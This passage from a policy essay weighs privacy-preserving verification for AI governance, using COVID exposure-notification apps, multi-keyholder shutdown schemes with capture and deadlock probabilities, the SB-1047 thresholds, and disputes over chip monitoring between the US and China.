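In April 2020 Apple and Google released software to help phones warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19. Phones exchanged random codes over Bluetooth, and each phone checked for itself whether it had recorded a code from an infected person. The design built on a protocol called DP-3T. The legal scholar Michael Veale helped develop DP-3T, as he and Lynskey explained in *Supplementary Written Evidence* to the UK Parliament. The computer scientist Seda Gürses also worked on it.

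Veale and Gürses have nevertheless argued that this kind of privacy technology can leave a platform's power intact. Apple and Google could not see who had met whom, but they decided what every health authority's app could do on their phones. France's elected government sought Apple's permission to carry out its own health policy. ISRF's *Surveillance capitalism in the time of Covid-19* (2020) recounts that the country's digital minister had to ask the company to loosen its privacy settings so that health authorities could receive contact data.

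Techdirt's *The Case For Contact Tracing Apps* counters that Apple and Google needed a design no government could abuse, because they operate in nearly every country, including authoritarian ones. Under their system, the authorities could not find out who had received a warning or force that person to act on it. Both arguments seem right, since the companies' control over phones protected people from their governments but also let two companies overrule those governments.

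AI verification could concentrate power in the same way. A chip maker whose keys sign every attestation could decide which machines count as trustworthy, even without seeing any secrets. Crypto AG's history is a warning about how a trusted supplier might use such a position. Bluemke and colleagues fear that one company could end up effectively "owning" the system for governing AI, and they recommend open protocols that, like the internet's, work with anybody's software. Open protocols would make it easier to replace a bad software supplier, but they would not help much with advanced chips, which few companies can make.

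Open code also does not guarantee that a tool suits the people it should protect. Rosenbloom's *Cryptography and Collective Power* finds that cryptography has both helped and hindered organising by grassroots political groups. Smaller countries and public-interest groups would therefore need a part in designing the tools, as well as permission to read the code.

### Approval by several keyholders

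Drexler and Buterin both try to limit the most dangerous powers by requiring several bodies to agree. How much this helps depends on whether the bodies are really independent.

Suppose five bodies each hold a key, and any three can approve a shutdown. Each body has a 0.2 probability of capture, meaning that it falls under the control of someone who would abuse its key. If the captures are independent, the probability that at least three bodies are captured is

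10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058.

The three terms cover the capture of exactly three, four and five bodies. Sharing the power reduces the risk from 20 percent, for a single keyholder, to about 6 percent. But if one event would capture all five bodies together, such as a coup in the country that appoints them, the risk is still 20 percent. If independent capture and joint capture are equally likely to be the right assumption, the risk is about 13 percent.

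In earlier plans, the keyholders were not very independent. In 1993 the US government introduced the Clipper Chip, which encrypted phone calls but let investigators recover the key. The government planned to split each key between two agencies, both in the executive branch. Kaufman's two keyholders, a court and an intelligence agency, would have come from different branches but still served the same government.

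Requiring more keys makes abuse harder but also makes deadlock more likely. Suppose each of the five bodies also has a 0.2 probability, independently of the others, of refusing a justified request or failing to answer in time.

| Keys needed | Chance that captured bodies can act alone | Chance that a justified request fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 26% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 6% |
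| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

No row is best for every purpose. Requiring four or five keys may be reasonable when an overseer wants to read a developer's private messages, because that can usually wait. When an attack in progress must be stopped immediately, a deadlock could be worse than a mistaken approval.

Buterin's scheme reverses the usual arrangement, because all three bodies must sign to keep the machines running. This disperses the power to continue, but any one body can stop every machine by refusing to sign. With the same probability of capture, the chance that all three are captured and keep signing through an emergency is only 0.8 percent, but the chance that at least one is captured is 49 percent.

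Buterin's view that merely having this ability would do little harm to developers until someone needed it seems too optimistic. If each body had a 1 in 1,000 chance each week of wrongly refusing to sign or suffering a technical failure, there would be about a 14 percent chance of a needless worldwide shutdown each year. Requiring only two of the three signatures would make such accidents very rare, but the chance that captured bodies could keep the machines running through an emergency would rise from 0.8 to about 10 percent.

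The rule that all machines stop together deters some abuse, because a country that forced a shutdown would also stop its own machines. The rule is a much weaker deterrent for a country with few AI chips, which could threaten to withhold its signature to win concessions on something else.

### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement depends on whether governments can write the rules before they know what the danger is. Private verification works best when everyone agrees on a precise question in advance, but questions about AI go out of date quickly. California's bill SB-1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to fine-tune. Buterin rejected the claim that the bill threatened open-source developers, but concluded that it was too closely tailored to the technology of its day. DeepSeek soon trained a leading model, V3, for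 a reported $6 million, and newer models were doing more of their computing while answering questions rather than during training.

The optimists have three answers. Liability rules can work without anyone predicting how an accident will happen, and a limit on all large-scale computing does not depend on how a particular model works. Drexler would also allow broader access when there is strong evidence of a threat. These answers are reasonable, but the last one restores some of the overseer's discretion that private verification was meant to remove. The unexpected message board in the Hugging Face attack supports the critics here.

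The sides also disagree about whether cheap verification would invite more rules. Rogaway observes that watching everyone has become cheaper than working out whom to watch. He also notes that the FBI under J. Edgar Hoover directed much of its domestic surveillance at lawful political activity. Governments may keep adding checks that cost and reveal almost nothing, because such checks are hard to argue against.

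Massachusetts is a mild example of expansion, because the state adopted the platform behind Boston's voluntary pay survey for a law that makes reporting compulsory. Many people would welcome that law, and it might have passed without the platform. In the European dispute over scanning messages, by contrast, there was enough resistance to keep encrypted messages out of the temporary law despite years of pressure for broader scanning. Buterin hopes to discourage expansion by making his scheme inconvenient, since few people would accept a laptop that had to go online every week for permission to work. The inconvenience would help, but only until somebody automated the weekly check.

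Whether small developers could afford verification depends more on staff costs than on computing costs, since legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck in the Gemini evaluations. These staff costs do not shrink much for a smaller company. If they came to $500,000 a year, they would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a developer with $500 million in revenue and 10 percent at one with $5 million.

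Exempting small developers solves this for a while. But Buterin estimates that a laptop can do what a supercomputer could do about five years earlier, so dangerous abilities may eventually reach developers below any threshold. Shared tools are a better long-term answer. SecureDNA screens DNA orders for free, and a public body could similarly pay for standard contracts, reviewed code and a common test facility.

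Finally, rival states may not accept the same devices. *Security without Dystopia* gives the optimists their best precedent, the Cold War inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to at each other's missile sites and factories. The agreements limited how often inspectors could come and what they could see. Each side also left its missile silos visible to the other's satellites. Both gained from knowing that the other was keeping its promises, even though they did not trust each other.

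Recent experience with AI chips is less encouraging. After the United States allowed NVIDIA to sell its H20 chip in China again, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip contained a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. NVIDIA denied that it did. Meanwhile, American lawmakers wanted tracking devices in chips to keep the chips from reaching China. A state is unlikely to accept a monitoring device that its rival designed to enforce an export ban.

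The H20 dispute is weaker evidence about jointly designed devices that apply to both sides. Buterin would limit everyone equally, and he criticises proposals for the United States to win an AI race and then force China to accept limits. Equal treatment would remove one reason to refuse, but each state would still have to make sure that the other had not hidden anything in the hardware. The two countries could test whether this is possible fairly cheaply by building a simple power sensor together and installing it in one data centre on each side.
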